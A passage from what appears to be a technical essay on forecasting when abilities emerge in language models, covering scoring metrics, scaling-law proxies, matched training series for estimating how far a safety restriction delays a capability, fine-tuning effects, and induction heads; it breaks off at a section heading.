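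Du and colleagues object that the perplexity of correct answers is the wrong measure, because the model has to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the losses on the right and wrong options of a two-option question both fall from 3.0 to 2.0 nats. The model now predicts the text much better, but it still gives each option 50% of their combined probability. If the loss on the wrong option instead falls only to 2.2, the right option's share rises to 55%.

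Xia and colleagues attribute OPT's gains on the tasks to a gradual divergence between the right and wrong options. But Du and colleagues read the same results as showing that the options diverge only near the end of training, and they take this as support for a threshold.

The wrong options also explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how the score is calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

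1. Take the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the available options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Count the answer as right if no other option has a larger share.

For each question, the result of each step was correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for log-probability was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After step 3, which brings in the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Step 4 weakened the relationship further.

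A model might give the correct option in a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest equally among the three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the answer counts as right. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, the answer counts as wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but that for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out when averaged over a benchmark, because a shift between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close in probability to the right answer.

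Brier scores also depend on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and using them did not restore the lost relationship with compute. A continuous score can therefore look smoother than accuracy and still be hard to predict. This qualifies the argument of the 2023 paper, whose three authors also worked on the later study.

The effect of a safety restriction on the test score also depends on how it changes the loss on the wrong options. If a restriction raises the loss on all four options by 0.02 nats, their shares and the test score stay the same. If it raises the loss only on the right option, a share of 25% falls to 24.6%. A developer who measures only the loss on correct answers can't tell these cases apart.

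### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can also stay flat because changes cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models from 19 families. They scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the probability given to the available options. This score avoids one problem with the ordinary Brier score because it doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options.

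They then sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by how well the models below the onset had done on them. On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, fell, and then rose again and kept rising. On the hardest questions, scores fell and then recovered. These trends roughly offset each other until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at about the compute where overall accuracy began to climb (3·10^22 FLOP).

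To use invented numbers, the average probability of the right answer might go from 0.27 to 0.35 to 0.30 on the easy half of a test, and from 0.23 to 0.15 to 0.20 on the hard half. The overall average would stay at 0.25, even though the models had changed considerably.

Wu and Lo suggest that small models first learn a misleading shortcut on hard questions. For example, one MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the onset gave the right answer an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to an option that would have been right without the "doesn't". For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which networks first overfit and then generalize better as they get larger.

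However, the way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have created part of the pattern. Models near chance will do well on some questions by luck or because they favor a particular letter, and these questions then count as easy. One of the "easiest" MMLU questions asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave the correct answer, option A, a probability of 0.44, perhaps only because they favor that letter. Wu and Lo checked their method by applying the same sorting to three tests on which models improve steadily, and the opposing trends did not appear. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because models score well above chance on those tests, so luck matters less.

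The study also shows that continuous measures can give conflicting results. The last column of the table uses the probability of the correct option out of everything the model could write, rather than out of the answer options alone.

| Test | Accuracy | Score based on share among the options | Score based on probability among all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Abrupt | Abrupt | Abrupt |
| Arithmetic (BIG-bench) | Abrupt | Abrupt | Smooth |
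| Persian-QA (BIG-bench) | Abrupt | Smooth | Smooth |

The measure in the last column is the smoothest, but on arithmetic and Persian-QA it tracks accuracy less closely than the measure in the middle column does. On the hardest questions in both tests, small models gave almost no probability to any option, so the last column's measure can't distinguish a model that is guessing from one that gives a wrong option the most probability.

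### When pass or fail is what matters

MMLU is the clearest case of a threshold that remains when the measure changes. Two separate teams found this, one with closely matched models and the other with many public ones. Other abrupt changes also persist under continuous measures. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch abruptly between ways of responding during training, even when the measure is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that runs with different seeds can form two groups even under a continuous loss. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It leaves open which changes in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

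For tasks with long exact answers, such as arithmetic, there is a strong case that the threshold is an artifact of the scoring rule, because larger tests revealed progress that smaller ones didn't detect. This doesn't refute the argument about delay, because a loss penalty delays abrupt and gradual scores equally if both depend only on loss.

The strict score is often the one people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with two wrong tokens may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences. On a word-unscrambling task, Wu and Lo found that token edit distance improved at first and then went flat. They also found that it was only weakly related to exact match, which is probably what users want. A smooth proxy can be useful for forecasting only if it tracks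 the score that matters.

Under exact-match scoring, a small loss penalty reduces the pass rate by a larger factor when the answer is longer. If a restriction adds d nats to the loss on every token of an n-token answer, it multiplies the pass rate by e^(−nd). The table uses d = 0.01.

| Answer length (tokens) | Successes that remain | Increase in attempts needed per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01× |
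| 10 | 90% | 1.1× |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7× |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22,000× |

If the penalty is constant, the middle column also shows the highest accuracy the model can reach. Even with unlimited compute, the loss on the answer can't fall below 0.01 nats per token, so the model can never get more than 37% of 100-token answers exactly right. A penalty that shrinks as the model improves doesn't impose this limit.

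These figures overstate the harm for many real tasks, because the formula applies only when there is a single acceptable text and errors can't be corrected. Several programs can solve the same problem, and a model that reasons step by step can notice and correct a mistake.

A model that sometimes gets a long answer right can benefit from repeated attempts, unlike a model that is only guessing on a multiple-choice exam. A model that passes 5.0% of the time needs about 20 attempts per success, compared with about 7 for a model that passes 13.5% of the time. If a program can check the answers, the developer can make up for the lower success rate by using more inference compute. If the ability is dangerous, a model with an exact-match score near zero may still succeed often enough for a patient attacker who can check the answers to exploit it.

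## Estimating the delay before the ability appears

A developer has to decide on a restriction before training the large model it would affect. At that point, every model the developer can test may still be at chance with or without the restriction, so pass-or-fail scores may show no difference. The developer can measure the penalty δ from loss curves, but not whether the restriction also moves the threshold η. For more evidence, the developer can train two matched series of small models and compare them on a smooth proxy, such as the log-probability of a correct solution.

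### Two matched series of models

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train one series of models without the restriction and another with it, at the same compute budgets. The budgets should span at least two orders of magnitude.
2. Tune each series separately and with equal effort, and repeat some runs with other seeds to see how much the results vary.
3. Measure the same proxy on every model.
4. For each restricted model, find the compute at which the unrestricted series reaches the same proxy value. Divide the restricted model's compute by that figure to get the equal-proxy ratio.
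5. Check whether the ratio changes with scale, and extrapolate it to the compute at which the ability should appear.

The table shows an invented example with two restrictions, A and B. The proxy is the loss on worked solutions to math problems, in nats per token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Unrestricted loss | Loss under A | Ratio for A | Loss under B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.200 | – | – | – | – |
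| 10^20 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.26 | 1.020 | 1.26 |
| 10^21 | 0.840 | 0.856 | 1.26 | 0.860 | 1.33 |
| 10^22 | 0.710 | 0.723 | 1.26 | 0.730 | 1.43 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the loss under restriction A is 0.013 higher than the unrestricted loss. The unrestricted loss fell by 0.13 over the preceding tenfold increase in compute, so it reached A's loss a tenth of the way back on the logarithmic scale, at 10^21.9 FLOP. Restriction A therefore requires 10^0.1, or 1.26, times as much compute to reach the same loss.

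Restriction A behaves as if it wasted a fixed share of compute, while B behaves as if it added a constant amount to the loss. If the unrestricted curve keeps flattening at the same rate, the ratio at 10^24 FLOP will still be 1.26 for A but about 1.7 for B. In the largest runs, the losses under the two restrictions differ by only 0.007 nats, so the developer needs precise measurements to choose between these forecasts.

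The equal-proxy ratio is the delay factor only if models with the same proxy value have the same ability, even when they come from different series. A developer can test this on an easier ability that appears at scales the developer can train. Suppose the restriction delays the onset of grade-school math by a factor of 1.3, and the equal-proxy ratio at that scale is also 1.3. The developer then has some reason to trust the proxy for harder math, although harder problems may require something that easier ones don't.

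When training data is restricted, comparing models at equal compute also avoids a problem with comparing them at equal loss, where the choice of held-out text can reverse which training set looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on a collection of computer code.

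### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a proxy that keeps the strict pass-or-fail rule but measures the pass rate more finely. The method samples answers to a question until one passes. If each sample passes with probability p, the first pass takes 1/p samples on average. A developer who continues until r passes can estimate p with a relative standard error of about 1/√r, however small p is.

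Sampling enough answers to measure a low pass rate can take much less compute than training. A model with a loss of 0.10 nats per token on 100-token answers passes about 0.0045% of the time, so it needs about 550,000 samples to get 25 passes. Generating them with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 10^17 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train the model on 20 billion tokens.

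Long answers also magnify small differences between the two series. An extra 0.01 nats on each token cuts the pass rate on 100-token answers by a factor of 2.7. With 25 passes from each model, the ratio of their pass rates has a relative standard error of about 28%, small enough to detect the drop. On 10-token answers, the same penalty lowers the pass rate by only 10%, so the developer needs about 800 passes from each model to detect it.

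The method requires a test that lucky guesses almost never pass, which rules out multiple-choice exams. Math problems with numerical answers can also be unsuitable. On GSM8K, always guessing the most common answer is right 2.6% of the time, which would hide a true pass rate of 0.7%. Programming problems whose solutions must pass several tests are more suitable. Many different programs can be correct, so the developer can't just calculate the probability of one reference answer.

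Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a law for repeated attempts at HumanEval, a programming test. Let Q be the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, for a model trained with compute C:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ′·log C·log k

The paper writes δ for the last coefficient; the prime added here distinguishes it from the loss penalty. The paper fits the law to models trained with less than 6·10^21 FLOP and to at most 32 attempts. On the held-out data, its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The law includes the last term because extra attempts helped more when a model had more training compute. A ratio measured at one value of k may therefore not hold at another, so a developer should compare restricted and unrestricted models at several values.

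### Scoring models on expert solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict much of a solution that someone else wrote. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to build 80 proxies for downstream performance. They run a model once over each expert solution and record how well it predicts each token, using ten measures such as the loss and whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. They then average each measure with eight different weightings, some of which emphasize rare tokens or tokens where the model is uncertain.

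One of their experiments resembles a comparison of matched series. They used small models, with 4 to 90 million parameters, that other researchers had trained on 25 different text collections, to predict which collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. With the best proxy, they ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

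Researchers can use a proxy to compare training choices long before scores become informative, but ranking two choices correctly is easier than measuring the difference between them. Most ranking mistakes probably involve choices with similar results, such as training with and without a restriction that raises loss only slightly.

Patel and colleagues also forecast how the test scores of one model, OLMo-3-7B, would change during training. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted ten test scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training.

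| Basis of the forecast | Average error over ten tests (percentage points) | Error on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on expert solutions | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Training compute | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The proxy gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests, but these were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and all the evidence comes from one training run. On six harder reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy to about four times the compute, with an error of about 3% of the proxy's range. They did not forecast when accuracy on those tests would rise above chance.

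No single proxy was best in every setting. For each forecast, the team chose the proxy whose early values best predicted its own later ones. This method favors smooth proxies but doesn't guarantee that they are relevant to the ability. A developer should choose the proxy before comparing restricted and unrestricted models, because with 80 candidates, some will make almost any restriction look harmless by chance.

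A developer can also use a model's internal states to predict its performance. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a small network to predict from these states whether a model would answer a question correctly. Its predictions scored 0.79 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for predictions from loss. But the network learns from the model's own answers, sampled eight times per question during pretraining, so it has almost no successes to learn from if nearly every answer is wrong.

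### Forecasting from compute or through a proxy

Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite of Patel and colleagues: forecasts made directly from compute beat those that went through a proxy. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their direct law for accuracy is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. The alternative takes two stages, first predicting the log-probability of correct answers from compute and then converting it to accuracy. The team fitted both methods to runs with up to 6·10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much.

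| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Direct from compute | 2.0% |
| Two stages, logistic conversion | 6.4% |
| Two stages, linear conversion | 6.7% |

The paper also lists the direct law's error on each of the 12 benchmarks. These errors average 4.7%, although the paper describes the 2.0% figure as an average over all benchmarks too. The highest is 13%, on a programming test.

Krajewski and colleagues compared finished models of many sizes, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Patel and colleagues followed one model during training. The curves relating compute to accuracy also had different shapes in the two studies. Neither study shows that one method is better in general.

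Even a 2% error matters when we measure a delay. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 60%, a 2% error in the score corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute, and a 6.4% error to a factor of about 1.9. The factor of 1.2 is nearly as large as the effect of restriction A in the example, and the factor of 1.9 is much larger.

The two-stage method's main disadvantage does not apply to matched series, though. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the method's poor forecasts to errors that accumulate over the two stages. But if restricted and unrestricted models share the same relation between proxy and accuracy, models with equal proxy values have equal accuracy. The developer can then estimate the delay from the relation between compute and proxy alone.

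The direct law also can't be fitted before onset. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. When they trained models on C4 alone, accuracy on math and programming stayed at chance, so they had no usable runs for fitting the law on those tasks.

A continuous measure doesn't always solve this problem. Snell and colleagues found that progress on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed abrupt even when they scored the models by log-probability. If the proxy is flat in both series, any ratio between them is noise.

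### Fine-tuning models that are still at chance

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompting doesn't. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints on four tasks and found that scores started to rise at a higher loss than when they prompted the same checkpoints. With more fine-tuning data, scores started to rise in even weaker models. At equal loss, the shift was about the same for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

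They used this pattern to predict when prompted models would gain the ability:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on subsets of the task data, some with only a few hundred examples.
2. Fit the corner formula to all the scores at once, with a threshold that depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D: η(D) = k·(log D)^a + c.
3. Set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt. The result is the predicted threshold for prompted models.

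Snell and colleagues then compared the prediction with the threshold fitted to all three model sizes, and counted it as successful if the two were within 0.1 nats. In the table, the horizon is the compute of the earliest model past onset divided by the compute of the most advanced model used for the prediction.

| Task | Error with all 3-billion checkpoints (nats) | Longest successful horizon | Error at that horizon (nats) |
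|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3× | 0.076 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9× | 0.044 |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3× | 0.026 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9× | 0.003 |

These results are impressive for models at or near chance, but the method is sensitive to the choice of checkpoints and data subsets. For MMLU, removing one more checkpoint raised the error from 0.076 to 0.66 nats. For CommonsenseQA, the team drew two random subsets of the data at each size. The error was 1.56 nats when they used only the first subset at each size, and 0.035 nats when they used only the second.

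The team also tried the method on APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost nothing. It predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, at roughly 325 billion parameters. Two ways of estimating the uncertainty gave ranges of 244 to 509 billion and 225 to 830 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model large enough to test the prediction.

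### Whether a paired comparison cancels the error

The four errors with all checkpoints have a root mean square of 0.04 nats, twice the 0.02-nat penalty in the earlier examples. At a reducible loss of 0.10, raising the threshold by 0.04 nats divides the predicted onset compute by 7, and lowering it by the same amount multiplies the compute by 18. Separate forecasts for the two series would therefore be useless for measuring a small delay unless their errors mostly cancel.

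Some of the error should cancel, because if the formula for η(D) has slightly the wrong shape, it will probably be wrong in the same direction for both series. Using the same fine-tuning examples and prompts, and checkpoints at the same compute, makes the errors more alike. But errors from random variation between training runs won't cancel.

Suppose each predicted threshold has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation c. The standard deviation of the error in their difference is σ·√(2(1 − c)). With σ = 0.04, this gives:

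| Correlation between the errors | Error in the threshold difference (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves an error almost as large as the penalty. The developer would need a correlation of about 0.99 to tell whether the restriction moved the threshold by 0.01 nats. Nobody has measured the correlation for a safety restriction.

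Even when the error in the difference between the two thresholds cancels, the estimate of each threshold is still uncertain. Suppose the developer knows for certain that the restriction doesn't move the threshold. If the reducible loss at the threshold is 0.10 plus or minus 0.04, a constant penalty of 0.02 nats still gives a delay factor anywhere from 2.4 to 9.8. Measuring the equal-proxy ratio at several scales narrows this range better than predicting two thresholds.

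The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the two generations of OpenLLaMA. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second generation would start to improve on MMLU at a higher C4 loss than the first. Both predictions were well within 0.1 nats of the true onset, but predicting the order correctly is little evidence that the method could detect a shift of 0.01 nats. The two generations also shared an architecture, and Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not work when the architecture changes.

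### When post-training brings the ability forward

If fine-tuning reveals an ability earlier, the restriction causes two delays, one for prompted models and another for fine-tuned ones. Under a constant penalty, the delay is shorter for fine-tuned models because they gain the ability at a higher loss, where the penalty is a smaller share of the reducible loss. Suppose prompted models gain an ability at a reducible loss of 0.10 and fine-tuned models at 0.20. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent and a penalty of 0.02 nats, the delay factor is 3.5 for prompted models and 1.8 for fine-tuned ones.

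For a company that fine-tunes all its products, 1.8 is the relevant figure. A fair comparison applies the same fine-tuning to both series. In this example, a restricted developer who fine-tunes needs only about 1/27 of the compute that an unrestricted developer needs to get the ability by prompting, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit because the unrestricted developer can fine-tune too.

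Fine-tuning can make a dangerous ability appear earlier. A safety team that only prompts its models could therefore conclude that a restriction has put the ability out of reach when someone who fine-tunes the same model could already use it. The fine-tuning need not be extensive. In Snell and colleagues' MMLU experiments, LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix, moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did, even with the smallest possible update. Learning a better prompt without changing the weights barely moved it. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or exposes one that the model already has.

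Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how far post-training can raise scores across thousands of public models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. Models without post-training were close to this score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on hard math problems and an instruction-following test.

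The boundary for math also moved over time. The table shows the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters in 2022 and 2026, the first and last years of the data.

| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard math problems) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

These gains can't all be attributed to post-training, because the comparison holds model size fixed but not compute, and newer models may have had longer training and better data. Still, the results suggest that prompting gives a reasonable estimate of the delay for exam knowledge but a poor one for math. A developer who measures a delay of 3.5 on prompted math problems may find a much smaller one after post-training.

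Zhang and colleagues also found that the scores of models without post-training often fell as compute rose, while the post-trained boundary rose much more consistently. This is a reason to fine-tune both series before comparing them, which also captures any effect the restriction has on plasticity. However, some of the boundary's consistency could come from taking the best of many models, an advantage a matched series won't have.

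### How poor tuning can swamp the penalty

Small models take little compute to train but are hard to tune, so Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, needed 256 random settings of the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters at each scale to get an accurate scaling law. With 64 settings, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly.

Loss varies between settings by much more than the penalties considered here. Only 7.9% of settings for a model with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. At four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, or 14 times a penalty of 0.02.

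Lourie and colleagues model losses near the optimum as a quadratic function of the settings. In this model, the share of settings within a margin m of the best is proportional to m^(h/2), where h is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. This lets us estimate how many settings a developer would have to try to get within 0.02 nats:

- With 4 million parameters and h = 2, about 1 setting in 180 is good enough.
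- With 134 million parameters and h = 1, about 1 in 13 is.

The values of h are illustrative, though Lourie and colleagues found that h falls to about one as models grow. They searched a very wide range, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, so a developer who starts from settings known to work will need fewer attempts.

The unrestricted design usually has that advantage because developers have spent years tuning standard transformers. A restricted model trained with that design's settings may therefore look worse than it is. Giving both series the same number of tuning attempts may not be enough if the restricted design is harder to tune. When Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of the normalization layers, they tried 128 settings at each scale for the standard placement. For the older placement, they tried over 500 at the two smaller scales because good settings were harder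 to find.

The same comparison shows how far a forecast can depend on the fitting method. The standard placement did better within the tested range. Fitting each design with its own irreducible loss predicted that the older design would eventually overtake it, but fitting both with the same irreducible loss predicted that the standard placement would stay ahead. Both methods predicted the largest models in the experiment about equally well, so the data could not show which forecast was right. A developer comparing restricted and unrestricted models could face the same choice between forecasting a penalty that persists and one that fades.

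Tuning at small scales takes relatively little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million. They recommend using a few widely separated scales rather than many close ones. They also decay the learning rate at the end of each run, which reduced the error of their extrapolated law by 98%.

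Good tuning doesn't make test scores predictable. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from earlier experiments and found that accuracy closely followed a simple law in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy fell with scale, went up and down, was noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly. The result also depended on the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had a different number of answer options.

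The 39% figure is for accuracy as a function of loss, not for how often smooth proxies succeed. But developers use proxies to predict accuracy, and they can't assume that the ability's curve will be smooth because the proxy's is.

### When a proxy should change the estimate

The estimate starts from the equal-loss ratio, the extra compute a restricted model needs to reach the same pretraining loss as an unrestricted one. This ratio is the best estimate of the delay if the restriction doesn't change the loss threshold. The table describes when results from matched series justify a different estimate.

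| Result | Change to the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| The equal-proxy ratio is below the equal-loss ratio at several scales and isn't rising, and the proxy predicted the delay of an easier ability | Lower |
| After identical fine-tuning, the ability appears in both series, with a smaller delay than loss implies | Lower, for fine-tuned models |
| The equal-proxy ratio is above the equal-loss ratio at several scales, and the proxy predicted the delay of an easier ability | Higher |
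| The equal-proxy ratio rises with scale by more than the variation between seeds and settings | Higher at onset than in the small runs |
| The two series have equal proxies, but the restricted one gains the ability later after identical fine-tuning | Higher |
| The proxy is flat in both series, or the difference is within the variation between seeds and settings | None |
| The proxy measures only the probability of correct answers on a multiple-choice test | None |

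Suppose restricted models need 1.8 times the compute to reach the same loss, but only 1.2 times to predict worked math solutions equally well. If the lower ratio holds over two orders of magnitude and also matches the delay on easier problems, 1.2 is the better estimate for harder math. If the developer has measured that ratio at only one scale, the delay could be anywhere between the two ratios, or longer if the penalty is constant.

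If a proxy can't distinguish the two series, the delay may still be greater than zero, so the developer should keep the estimate based on loss and widen the range around it. The developer should do the same if the ability depends on an internal mechanism that hasn't begun to form in either series, because the proxy can then give the same results for both even if the restriction will prevent the mechanism from forming.

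## What forms inside a model at onset, and why timing varies between runs

Developers can't use a smooth proxy to anticipate a mechanism that hasn't begun to form, so several teams have looked inside models as an ability appears. In the cases they understand best, the model acquires a small mechanism within a short stretch of training. Whether and when this happens depends partly on chance.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

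Total loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns every skill abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Models learn the most useful units first. The smooth curve then follows in four steps:

1. The k-th most useful skill helps to predict a share p_k of all tokens, and p_k falls as a power of k: p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).
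2. Learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that use it from b to a.
3. A model that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).
4. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls towards a as a power of the number of skills.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss falls as N^−α, as in the Chinchilla formula. The model still learns each skill abruptly, but each one lowers the average loss only slightly. For example, a skill that cuts the loss from 3 nats to 1 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by 0.002 nats, a tenth of the 0.02-nat penalty in the earlier examples.

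Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, using 500 subtasks, some common and most rare. For each subtask, the network receives 100 bits and must output whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss followed a power law.

When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens of real text across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. Either a typical token draws on several skills, or much of language doesn't depend on all-or-nothing skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a jump in a task's score could come from one reusable computation or from several partial ones, so a jump alone doesn't show which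 explanation is right.

The theory also underestimates how steeply loss falls with training data. It predicts a power law with exponent α/(α+1). The refitted Chinchilla value of α is 0.348, so the predicted exponent is 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually predicts too low an exponent for training steps as well.

Even so, the theory explains why abilities would have loss thresholds, which Du and colleagues did not explain. If all models learn the same skills in the same order, the loss indicates how many skills a model has learned, and therefore which ones. An ability that needs the 200th skill appears when a model's loss falls to the level that corresponds to 200 skills, whatever the model's size. This explanation works only if the order holds. If a restriction makes a model skip one skill but learn the rest, the loss no longer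 indicates whether the model has learned that skill.

### Induction heads, the best-understood case

The clearest example of a mechanism that forms at onset is the induction head, which lets a model continue a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that read information from selected earlier tokens, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two of them produce this behavior.

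1. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head itself, looks for a position that carries the current token as its predecessor. At the second "cat", it finds "sat" and raises that word's probability.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers of attention to form one. In the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. The 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th to about 0.4 nats easier. One-layer models never formed induction heads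 or made this gain.

The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss, which is unusual. Olsson and colleagues remark that something like the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Not all predictions improved. In a passage that mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter", the models became worse at predicting "Potter", because they had started to continue the earlier pattern.

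To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token directly. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of their use of context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing on an artificial labeling task, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the induction circuit formed.

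The architecture experiment is relevant to the argument about restrictions because a small design change made an ability appear earlier and allowed one-layer models to learn it. A developer forbidden to make this change would get the ability later, and one limited to a single standard layer would never get it, however much compute they used.

### The same model with ten different seeds

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds of each size. The four tasks were copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and identifying an indirect object. Each task was a single prompt, and they counted a model as having the ability once the right token was its most probable prediction.

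On the copying task, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average, but onset varied widely among models of the same size. The probability of the right token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the jump.

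To find what had changed between those two checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues took a head's attention pattern, the weights it gives to each earlier token, from the checkpoint after onset and imposed it on the same head in the one before. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the jump in probability at the earlier checkpoint. No single head was enough. Copying, for example, needed both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied.

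This is causal evidence that the older checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns but already had most of the other things it needed. However, the team picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The tasks are also simple, and all the models have fewer than 1 billion parameters.

The timing varied between prompts as well as between seeds. One model could learn to copy two strings at different steps, even though it used many of the same heads for both. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over these jumps, so its score can rise gradually even though performance on each question changes abruptly. This could explain why Du and colleagues saw gradual improvement below their threshold despite sudden changes inside the model.

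Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why the wait is so variable. In one, the model had to learn which cells of a row determine the next row. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased its attention towards the right cells, it learned almost at once. Most of the training time had gone into searching for the pattern. More attention heads made the search faster, probably because each head is another chance to find it.

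Depth had opposite effects on the two artificial tasks. Deeper models did better on the row task when they also had to infer which of 64 rules applied. The second task, computing the parity of a few scattered bits, needed only one layer, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it within 10,000 steps. Limiting depth would delay the first ability and might make the second appear earlier.

### Success and failure as separate clusters

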